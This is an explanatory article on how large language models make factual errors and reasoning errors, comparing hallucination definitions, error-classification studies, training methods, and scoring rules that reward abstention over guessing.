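# Factual errors and reasoning errors in large language models, and why faulty reasoning is harder to correct

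## What the two kinds of error are and how a model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model can make a factual error, by getting a fact wrong, or a reasoning error, by drawing a conclusion that does not follow from facts it has right. Developers try to correct both, but a tool that works on one often does little for the other.

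A *factual error* is a false statement about the world, regardless of the reasoning around it. A *reasoning error* is a step that does not follow from the premises and earlier steps, even if every fact in it is true. This definition relies on the ordinary idea of logic, which Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* as making sure that premises support conclusions. They use "reasoning failure" more broadly, for any response that departs markedly from logical coherence, relevance to the context or factual correctness, so a wrong date would count. That usage suits a review that collects every sort of failure, but it is too broad for comparing factual errors with reasoning errors.

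### The Moon landing example

A model is asked how many years passed between the first crewed Moon landing and the opening of the Berlin Wall. The landing was in 1969 and the Wall opened in 1989, so the answer is 20. Here are four ways a model could get it wrong.

| What the model writes | Answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The landing was in 1969 and the Wall opened in 1991; 1991 − 1969 = 22 | 22 | One date is false; the subtraction is sound |
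| The landing was in 1969 and the Wall opened in 1989; 1989 − 1969 = 30 | 30 | Both dates are right; the subtraction is wrong |
| The landing was in 1968 and the Wall opened in 1988; 1988 − 1968 = 20 | 20 | Both dates are false, and the errors cancel |
| One was in the sixties and the other in the eighties, so 20 years passed | 20 | Every statement is true; the conclusion does not follow |

The argument from decades is invalid because its premise is consistent with any gap from 11 to 29 years, although its answer happens to be correct. Someone who marks only the final numbers will therefore reject one answer with a factual error and one with a reasoning error, and accept one of each. The mark does not show whether the reasoning was sound or, if the answer is wrong, why it is wrong.

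Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, that a developer cannot tell from final-answer accuracy which repair to make. If a calculation starts from an unsupported value, the repair starts with the source of that value, whereas an arithmetic error made with the right value is repaired in the arithmetic first. Later steps that reused the mistake also need repair. Correcting the final number would not have fixed those steps in one of their cases, in which a model gave the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, got three more remainders wrong, and used the wrong remainders in later products.

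Some errors could be classed as either kind, so the distinction needs a convention. "1989 − 1969 = 30" is a false statement and could be called a factual error about arithmetic. It counts as a reasoning error because the model derived it from two numbers it already had, and the remedy is to redo the step. Conversely, an error that comes from a false premise can look like bad logic. Yu and colleagues cite work on graph coloring, a puzzle in which no two connected points may share a color, where models invented connections and then reasoned soundly from the wrong graph.

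A model can also fail to combine facts or skills that it handles correctly on their own. Song and colleagues review studies in which models handled each of two facts, or each of two math problems, separately and then failed a question that needed both. In the Moon landing example, such a model would give both dates correctly and subtract correctly in exercises, but still answer 30. Many of these studies date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models much weaker than current ones, so they are better evidence that this failure occurs than of how common it is now.

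*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes a factual error that a model makes while reasoning even though it has the relevant knowledge. For example, the model correctly gives a date as 1989 when asked directly, but writes 1991 halfway through a longer solution. Asking about the fact alone distinguishes this *context-sensitive factual error* from a *knowledge gap*, in which the model gives 1991 both times.

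### What "hallucination" means

Much of the research on these errors calls them "hallucinations", a word with no settled meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In summarization it came to mean anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) accordingly treats hallucination as the opposite of *faithfulness*, which is consistency with the source. It treats *factuality*, which is agreement with the facts of the world, separately.

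A summary can be faithful to its source without being true, or the reverse. Suppose an article misprints the year the Berlin Wall opened as 1991, and a user asks a model to summarize it. If the model repeats 1991, its summary is faithful to the article but false. Changing the year to 1989 without noting the change would make the summary true but no longer faithful.

As models began answering questions without a source document, researchers extended the term "hallucination" to cover false content in general. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence, and they keep factuality and faithfulness as the two main branches. Naming Jeddah instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia falls under factuality. Faithfulness covers departures from the user's instructions or the supplied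 text, as well as logical inconsistency, which they illustrate with a model that calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50. This example fits awkwardly under faithfulness because the model had no source to misrepresent and got the answer wrong by adding before multiplying.

Several other surveys count invalid logic as hallucination. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists logical inconsistencies beside factual errors, and *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) includes "factual or logical incongruence" in its criteria. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into knowledge-based and logic-based, which is close to the division between factual and reasoning errors. They separate the two kinds by remedy. Retrieval (fetching documents for the model to use) addresses missing or false knowledge,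 and methods that strengthen reasoning address invalid inference.

Liu and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as making a claim that is false in the "reference world", meaning whatever serves as the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the real world. They treat a bad plan built on correct beliefs as a different kind of mistake. Their definition therefore misses invalid arguments whose parts are all true. In the Moon landing question, "30 years passed" is a hallucination because it is a false claim. The argument from decades is not, because it contains no false claim, although its reasoning is no better.

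In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty (a model answering "I'm not sure"), but only four said their own work had done so. A reported fall in hallucination may therefore reflect fewer reasoning errors, fewer admissions of doubt, or neither. For comparing factual and reasoning errors, the most useful definition of hallucination is fluent, confident content that is false or unsupported, which in practice mostly means factual errors.

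### How a model learns to answer

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage gives errors of both kinds a way in.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next piece of text better. The same parameters hold what the model retains about facts, such as the events of 1969, and about how arguments usually run, so developers have no separate table of facts to edit. Pretraining also rewards likely text, which is often but not always true. Li and colleagues note that many researchers regard the randomness of this kind of prediction as a major source of hallucination.

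The next stage is *fine-tuning on demonstrations*, in which developers supply prompts with good answers and the model learns to imitate the answers. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a team at Amazon did this with 9.01 million examples. Math made up 12.7% of the examples but 29.4% of the text that counted in training, because worked solutions are long. The team commissioned no new human writing and drew on 17 public datasets, several of which contained answers written by other models. A demonstration may therefore come from a model, and a model that imitates it can pick up both its false dates and its bad reasoning steps.

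The later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers that receive scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their judgments. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) describes this stage as teaching taste, with the reward model as a learned judge.

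*Reinforcement learning on checkable answers* replaces the learned judge with a program that compares a final answer with the known one or checks whether code passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose this over RLHF because every prompt in their data had an unambiguous check, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise could dominate the training signal. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that this also removes a component that a model could learn to game, but that the signal shows only whether an attempt succeeded, not where it went wrong. On the Moon landing question, a checker that looks for "20" gives full reward to both the answer with two false dates that cancel and the argument from decades. Developers can also score individual steps, but then they need a person or a model able to judge a step.

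The order of the stages varies. Verma puts preference tuning before training on checkable answers. Chang and colleagues ran RLHF last because they reasoned that a judge of open-ended answers is the easiest to exploit, so the model should spend the least time training against it. In their model, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 68.2 to 73.5, while the score on a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 90.8 to 88.0. RLHF raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%.

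Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources for evidence that training a model to reason makes it worse on facts, and found none that established this for any specific intervention under matched conditions. One of the studies they discuss compared 12 pairs of systems. All four pairs trained on demonstrations before reinforcement learning improved on both of the study's factual tests, while the three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of them, TriviaQA. But the systems also differed in their data, rewards and training methods, so the comparison cannot establish that reasoning training caused these changes.

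Training also matters for reasoning errors because it affects how much of a model's working people can see. A *chain of thought* is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and a *reasoning model* is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought. If a model writes only "30", an outsider cannot tell whether it got a date wrong or subtracted incorrectly. A chain of thought can show which error occurred, but Yu and colleagues caution that it is generated text and may not be a record of the computation that produced the answer. They also note that some providers show users only a summary of it, or nothing.

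### Four questions behind "hard to correct"

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning errors are harder to detect than traditional hallucinations, and potentially more harmful, because they occur within arguments that look valid. This is a plausible reason to expect them to be harder to correct, but detection is only the first step. Someone must also supply the right version, change the model so that it stops making the error, and check that the change worked. Which kind of error is harder to deal with may vary from step to step.

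A checker can find a wrong date by looking it up in an encyclopedia, without reading the rest of the answer. Judging a reasoning step requires reading it together with its premises, which is possible only if the step is written out. Yet people do not always find it harder to agree on faulty steps than on unsupported premises. When two members of Yu's team independently labeled 48 complete chains of thought, containing 334 steps, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.730 for invalid inferences and 0.653 for unsupported premises. The sample is small, and two people can agree and both be wrong, but the result is a reason not to assume that faulty reasoning is harder to judge.

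Correct dates are on record, and retrieval can supply them to the model. Liu and colleagues observe that retrieval does not help when the answer has to be inferred, as with the question of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. Some reasoning errors are easier to correct than others. A calculator can supply the answer to 1989 − 1969 as easily as an encyclopedia can supply the year 1989, but somebody has to write a different argument to repair the argument from decades.

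A single fact looks easier to correct in a model than faulty subtraction, because only one item has to change, such as 1991 to 1989. Teaching a model that 1989 − 1969 is 20 does little good if it still answers 31 for 1990 − 1969. A review by Song and colleagues describes studies in which models multiplied large numbers by matching surface patterns instead of following a procedure, and made most of their errors in the middle digits. Training them on a list of corrected products would not have fixed that. But facts can also be hard to correct. The same review covers the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", so a model trained on a fact may not be able to give it when the question is reversed.

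A developer can check a corrected date by asking for it again in several wordings and from several directions. A correct final answer is only weak evidence that a reasoning step has been fixed, because bad reasoning can also produce 20. Seeing that the step itself is now correct isn't enough either. Yu and colleagues point to experiments in which models accepted a valid correction to one step but still gave a wrong final answer. In the subtraction example, a model could correct the step to 20 and still finish with 30.

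## Telling which kind of error a model made

Before repairing a wrong answer, a developer needs to know which kind of error produced it. Asking the model about a suspect fact by itself can distinguish a knowledge gap from a context-sensitive factual error, but someone first has to find the suspect fact and turn it into a question.

### Asking for the fact on its own

Xiaomeng Hu and colleagues at Zhejiang University built a procedure around this idea in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*. The procedure needs the model under test and a larger model as judge.

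1. The model under test solves a problem and writes out its steps.
2. The judge compares the final answer with the known one. If the two match, the solution counts as correct and the procedure ends.
3. If they don't match, the judge looks for the first sentence that sends the solution wrong. A sentence that contradicts the problem or the model's own earlier steps is a *context conflict*. A sentence that is false in itself is a factual error.
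4. The judge rewrites the factual error as a standalone question, and the model under test answers it without seeing the rest of the solution. A wrong answer points to a knowledge gap, and a right one to a context-sensitive factual error.

Suppose a model writes that the Moon landing was in 1969 and the Berlin Wall opened in 1991, so 22 years passed. The first error is the 1991 date, so the standalone question is "In what year did the Berlin Wall open?" If the model answers 1991, it has a knowledge gap. If it answers 1989, it made a context-sensitive error. If the problem had given the year as 1989 and the model still wrote 1991, the error would be a context conflict, and there would be no follow-up question.

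The procedure classifies faulty reasoning less clearly. The judge's instructions count arithmetic slips such as 7 × 8 = 54 as factual errors, along with false algebra and invalid steps in solving an equation. A model that wrote "1989 − 1969 = 30" would therefore be asked "What is 1989 − 1969?" If it answered 20, the procedure would label the slip a context-sensitive *factual* error, even though the model had both dates right and got only the subtraction wrong.

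The argument from decades would stop at step 2 because its answer, 20, is correct. If the answer had been 25, the judge would have had to turn the argument into a question with one clear answer. "How many years separate an event in the sixties from one in the eighties?" doesn't have one clear answer.

Hu and colleagues ran the procedure on 2,500 math problems with two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which have about 4 billion parameters each. The judge was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, then also classified the Instruct model's solutions. The table's last column shows results for the Instruct model after the extra training described below.

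| Share of problems | Qwen3-235B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.3% | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Context-sensitive factual error | 22.8% | 21.0% | 16.9% |
| Context conflict | 7.1% | 10.2% | 7.7% |
| Knowledge gap | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

The first judge classified 68% of the Instruct model's wrong answers as context-sensitive errors and only 11% as knowledge gaps. The Thinking model made fewer errors overall, and knowledge gaps were even rarer, but most of its errors were still context-sensitive.

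The second judge put the context-sensitive share at 59%, which still makes it the largest category. But two judges can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual solutions, and these two counted different numbers of correct final answers, although those should be easy to count.

A single retest can also mislead by chance. A model that gets a certain subtraction right nine times in ten will sometimes get it wrong in a long solution and right on the retest, even if the surrounding text had no influence. A better test would ask the standalone question many times and compare the error rate with the rate inside solutions.

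Hu and colleagues do have separate evidence that context interferes. They told Qwen3-235B to add related but irrelevant statements to existing problems without changing the answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the Instruct model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% and the Thinking model's from 94.8% to 81.5%. On harder problem sets, accuracy fell by 6 to 8 points. This is good evidence that irrelevant text can make a model less accurate, though a distraction in the question is not quite the same as one in the model's own working. Any added statement that accidentally changed a problem's answer would also have exaggerated the effect.

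### An error that fits neither kind

Context-sensitive errors have features of both factual and reasoning errors. They are false statements about the world, but the model already has the right fact, so teaching it that fact would achieve little. The error occurs when the model uses the fact, so the remedy has to change how the model works through a problem.

The "nearly 70%" figure that Hu and colleagues report needs careful interpretation for the same reason. The "facts" in a math solution are mostly formulas and the results of calculations. In one of their examples, a model correctly listed all eleven proper divisors of 220 but added them up to 304 instead of 284. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that small models make mistakes in operations they can perform than that they misstate dates and names they know.

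*FinEval-KR* (2025), an evaluation of models on financial problems, tests for missing knowledge by giving the model the original problem again, along with the knowledge that a judge model found missing from its first attempt. It attributes the error to a lack of knowledge if the error disappears, and to poor reasoning if the model makes the same error at the same step.

The two tests can classify the same mistake in opposite ways. For example, a model may know that the Wall opened in 1989 but write 1991 in its solution. If an evaluator adds the right year to the problem and the model then answers 20, the FinEval-KR rule counts the error as a knowledge deficiency. Hu's standalone question would show that the model already had the knowledge. Using both tests would be more informative than using either alone, because a model that answers correctly on both has the fact but needs a reminder.

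### Rewarding steps that other attempts support

If a model already has the right fact, its other attempts at the problem will often contain it. Hu and colleagues use this in training by modifying *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, here eight, and training favors those that score above the group's average. GRPO normally gives every step in an attempt the same credit. Their version adjusts the credit for each step, making it a kind of process reward.

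The model being trained compares each step with the other seven attempts. An attempt that supports the step raises its score, one that contradicts it lowers the score, and one that does neither has no effect. Attempts with a correct final answer count for 0.8 each, and the rest count for 0.2. Suppose one attempt dates the opening of the Berlin Wall to 1991, four correct attempts contradict it, and three wrong ones repeat it. The step scores −3.2 + 0.6 = −2.6, so it gets less credit than the other steps if its attempt succeeded, or more blame if the attempt failed. The adjustment is at most 20% either way, and the method needs no outside source of facts.

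After this training, context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8% of problems to 16.9%, while context conflicts rose slightly. These changes are relative to the untrained model, so ordinary GRPO might have produced some of the improvement. Across three small models, the new method's average score on seven math and factual tests was 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO's and 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than the best rival method's. Each training step took 43% to 46% longer.

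The method works best when errors are scattered, because if most attempts give the same false date, few contradict it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), which tested six models on inferences from clinical statements, also reports that errors recurred consistently across attempts. It attributes this to the models applying a faulty rule of thumb each time, even where they appeared to encode the correct rule. Comparing attempts would expose few such errors.

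### What audits find in different fields

Several research groups have sorted models' errors by type, and most did so without asking the models standalone questions. Their results depend heavily on the task and on how they distinguish knowledge from reasoning.

For *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians marked errors in models' answers about published case reports. They attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning, such as getting causes or the order of events wrong, rather than to missing knowledge. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, advises caution because the figure comes from one study and one dataset. The choice of tasks is another reason for caution, since putting events in order, interpreting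 lab results and proposing diagnoses all leave more room for bad reasoning than a question about a drug's ingredients would.

An audit of real patient records found an even larger share of reasoning errors. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, had GPT-OSS-120B review the medication of 277 patients in northwest England, and an experienced clinician checked the results. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem with their prescriptions, but its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277. The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients and classed 25 (14%) as factual and 153 (86%) as failures of "contextual reasoning".

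In 51 of those 153 failures, the model was overconfident, usually acting before it had gathered enough information. In 49, it applied a guideline without adjusting for the patient. For example, it recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman restart every heart drug she had stopped nine months earlier. In another 23, it had the right goal but pursued it unsafely, such as by abruptly stopping a drug that patients should taper off.

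The other 30 came from misunderstanding how British healthcare works. One patient had prescriptions for ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, and the model mistook the second for a duplicate, although no single tablet supplies the intended dose of 3.75 mg. Normand and colleagues attribute these failures to a gap in the model's knowledge, because few written sources explain such conventions. Counting the 30 as factual errors gives 55 failures of knowledge and 123 of reasoning, which lowers the ratio of reasoning to knowledge failures from about six to one to just over two to one. Some of the remaining 123 may also reflect missing information, since the records contained no free-text notes and nothing about the patients' goals of care.

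Even some of the 25 factual errors may not be knowledge gaps. The model misidentified the heart drug Monomil XL in three cases, once as containing a blood thinner, once as a calcium channel blocker and once as an opioid. A standalone question about the drug would show whether the model can identify it correctly.

Few errors in math come from a lack of knowledge. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) examined by hand 583 problems from a standard test that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had answered wrongly. They chose not to use a model as judge because earlier studies had found that models detect and classify errors less reliably on some datasets than on others. Some solutions had more than one error. The team found 230 logical errors, 185 misunderstandings of the problem, 135 errors in arithmetic or algebra, and only 32 cases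 in which the model misremembered a formula or confused two concepts. The most common logical error, with 77 cases, was misusing a theorem, for example by applying it where its conditions did not hold.

Under the instructions Hu and colleagues gave their judge, all 135 arithmetic and algebra errors would count as factual unless they contradicted something earlier in the solution. That could raise the factual total from 32 to as many as 167 without any change in the model's behavior, and misused theorems would raise it further. Percentages from different audits therefore can't be compared until their categories are matched.

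In *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, Ga and Chang (2025) gave three models 20 earth science questions with graphs, maps and diagrams, and analyzed the 36 wrong answers. They attributed the largest share, 43%, to misreading the visual material, which is neither a factual nor a logical error. They attributed another 25% to reasoning, 17% to what they call knowledge or generation errors, and 15% to misapplied concepts.

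Only two of the 36 were false statements of outside fact, such as GPT-4o placing the extinction of a group of marine organisms in the wrong geological period. The study also files another four under knowledge or generation, but these are arguably reasoning errors, because the model relied on background knowledge instead of checking the diagram. The sample is small, and one of the tested models, Gemini, helped draft the categories, but the study still illustrates that a model can fail by misreading the question even when its facts and reasoning are sound.

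Counting each wrong answer once can also hide a mixture of causes. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) instead scores each step on whether its facts are correct and on how much it narrows down the final answer. A step can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, "The Wall opened in 1991" is false but moves the solution forward. "The Wall was made of concrete" doesn't help, even though it is true. Because the second score measures progress rather than validity, a bad inference that leads toward the expected answer could still score well on it.

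*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) measures how much of the knowledge in a solution is right and how much of the necessary knowledge the solution includes. In five small models, 98% to 99% of the knowledge in solutions with correct answers was right, compared with 81% to 85% in solutions with wrong answers. Solutions with wrong answers also left out more of the necessary knowledge. False or missing knowledge may therefore still matter even when audits classify most errors as reasoning errors.

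### Whether the two kinds differ inside the model

All of this evidence comes from what models write. Researchers have also looked for differences between the two kinds of error in a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. If recalling a fact and drawing a conclusion were separate processes, developers might be able to identify an error, or even repair it, where it arises.

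*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) divides a model's work into first retrieving knowledge and then adjusting the result by reasoning. It places knowledge mainly in the lower layers, which process the text first, and reasoning in the higher ones. The adjustment helped in math, physics and chemistry but could hurt in fields that depend more on knowledge. This fits the context-sensitive error, in which a model is right when it answers immediately but wrong when it reasons at length.

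In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that activations also reveal what a model is doing at a given point. They used GPT-5 to label passages of models' math solutions with one of eight operations, including recall (retrieving a formula or definition) and deduction (drawing a conclusion from premises). They then trained a simple classifier to identify the operation from the activations. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier scored 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.849 for a classifier given only the words. The operations were easiest to tell apart in the middle layers. This does not contradict Yang, because an operation may be easiest to recognize in a different layer from the one that performs it.

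The same team then looked at solutions with wrong final answers. The classifier scored 0.955 on passages with an error and 0.971 on matching passages without one. The drop was clearest for deduction and arithmetic, and there was hardly any for recall. Taken at face value, this means the model's activations look slightly less like deduction when the deduction is faulty, but look like recall whether or not the recalled fact is true. That would make some reasoning errors easier to detect from activations than factual errors, contrary to the usual view.

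This result is weak evidence, however, because the differences are small and GPT-5's labels matched the majority of human annotators on only 64 of 84 sampled passages. Jeong and colleagues also define "factual error" to include invalid logical steps, wrong arithmetic and misapplied theorems, so they compare passages that contain any sort of error with passages that contain none. The comparison shows that recall and deduction differ as activities, but it doesn't test whether false facts and bad inferences differ as errors.

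*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) suggests that factual and reasoning errors share a common signal. It describes a detector that reads how a model's activations change from layer to layer, and roughly where they end up, as the model processes a question with a candidate answer. The detector was trained on one reasoning benchmark at a time to pick the correct answer from a set. It then outperformed every rival detector in the paper on tests of factual completion and fact verification, which it had never seen. The paper concludes that the detector picks up correctness in general, not the soundness of one kind of reasoning.

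The training data weakens that conclusion. The "reasoning" benchmarks include ARC and OpenBookQA, which consist of school science questions, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Many wrong answers on these benchmarks are factual errors, so the detector had probably learned from such errors already. A cleaner test would be to train the detector on invalid arguments with true premises, then check whether it can identify a false date. The paper also cites earlier work in which simpler detectors, trained on different tasks, relied on nearly unrelated patterns in the activations, which is hard to reconcile with a single signal of correctness.

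The findings on activities and on errors are compatible. A model could retrieve a date in one set of layers, subtract in another, and still carry a shared trace of whether the result is right. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also sets out to measure the two abilities separately, but it warns against inferring that they are strictly separate. It observes that a model can fail because it does not properly integrate knowledge that is available to it. Context-sensitive errors seem to be failures of this sort.

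## Correcting a factual error

A developer who finds that a model gives the wrong year for the opening of the Berlin Wall can supply the right year along with the question, train the model to answer "I don't know", or change the information stored in its parameters. How well these remedies work is the baseline for judging whether reasoning errors are harder to correct.

### Looking the fact up

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. A search system finds documents that seem relevant to the user's question and adds passages from them to the text the model reads before answering. If a passage gives the year as 1989, the model can copy that year instead of relying on its parameters, and the user can check the answer against the source.

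Each answer then requires a search and more text for the model to process. The extra text can also lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that irrelevant statements made models less accurate on math problems. Above all, the answer now depends on what the search finds. According to Geo News' *New ChatGPT model, GPT-5.2, caught fetching content from Musk's Grokipedia*, the Guardian asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the model cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, nine times. It cited Grokipedia mostly on obscure subjects, where a model most needs to look things up.

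The British fact-checking organization Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims circulating online. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim just before publishing an article debunking it, then asked again afterward. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London over the city's priorities. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

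Some chatbots corrected themselves after Full Fact published, often citing its article, but others repeated the error. Publishing the right fact doesn't guarantee that a model will find or use it. The trial can't show how often chatbots are wrong on ordinary questions, because the 39 errors are a count, not a rate, and Full Fact chose claims that were likely to mislead.

When search is unavailable, the model has to say so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes a test in which models get a task that would normally need a search but have no search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did.

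### Why models invent some facts

Without search, a model can draw only on its parameters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern. A model that has learned to subtract can work out a subtraction it has never seen, but knowing a million other birthdays won't help it with Kalai's. To show what follows from this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "judged true" whenever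 the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible falsehoods) − δ

For birthdays the second term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. So a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements about birthdays will write the wrong date at least about 20% of the time. If it can only guess on the test, it will misjudge half of the statements, and nearly every birthday it writes will be false.

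The number of birthdays in this group depends on how often each one appears in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Their reasoning resembles a method for estimating how many species a naturalist has missed. When many species appear only once in a sample, many others probably don't appear at all. Likewise, when many facts appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it.

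This floor exists even if every sentence in the training text is true, and errors in the text would probably raise it. But it applies to a model that has only been pretrained, which imitates the range of text it was trained on. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, so later training can bring the error rate below the floor by teaching the model to abstain. Retrieval can also bring it below the floor by supplying the missing fact.

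The same analysis also covers mistakes that aren't about obscure facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. Counting letters follows a rule, so a better model can learn to do it for any word. In this respect, a reasoning error should be easier to eliminate than an error caused by a missing fact, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model can't work out by reasoning better.

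### Rewarding "I don't know"

Models often guess when they could abstain, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even with a 1% chance, guessing has the higher expected score. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, and developers who select models by these scores will favor the one that guesses.

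"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to abstain.

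| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, threshold of 0.75 | Better choice under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 60% | +0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | +0.90 | +0.60 | Answer |

Abstaining also withholds correct answers. If a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and withholds them all, it avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use, so the threshold has to be adjustable. The rule also relies on the model's confidence matching its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

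The rule is harder to apply to a long argument. Suppose a model gives each of ten independent steps a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 60%, so the model should abstain at a threshold of 75%, even though each step is very likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't change developers' incentives while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing, so those benchmarks need new scoring. They show that guessing scores best, but they don't measure how much of the guessing comes from grading. Human raters who prefer confident answers could also push models to guess. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and related methods reduce some factual errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

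### How often recent models are wrong

AI companies publish some of their models' factual error rates in *system cards*, reports that accompany a release. The rates depend heavily on the questions and on whether the model can search.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives results for two 2025 versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an Anthropic system card, gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. In the table below, the share of questions that GPT-5 declined and the share that Mythos Preview got right are calculated by subtracting the published shares from 100%. The last column shows the score under the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.75.

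| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025, SimpleQA | 46% | 49% | 5% | −1.01 |
| GPT-5, October 2025, SimpleQA | 44% | 52% | 4% | −1.12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, single-language articles | 32.7% | 12.1% | 55.2% | −0.04 |

The tests differ, so the table can't rank the two companies' models, but it does show two ways of handling questions a model can't reliably answer. GPT-5 answered nearly every question and was wrong about half the time, whereas Mythos Preview declined more than half the questions and got about 73% of the rest right, close to the threshold. Under ordinary grading, GPT-5's results would look better. Mythos Preview doesn't always decline as often as it did on the multilingual test. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, it answered 70.2% of questions correctly.

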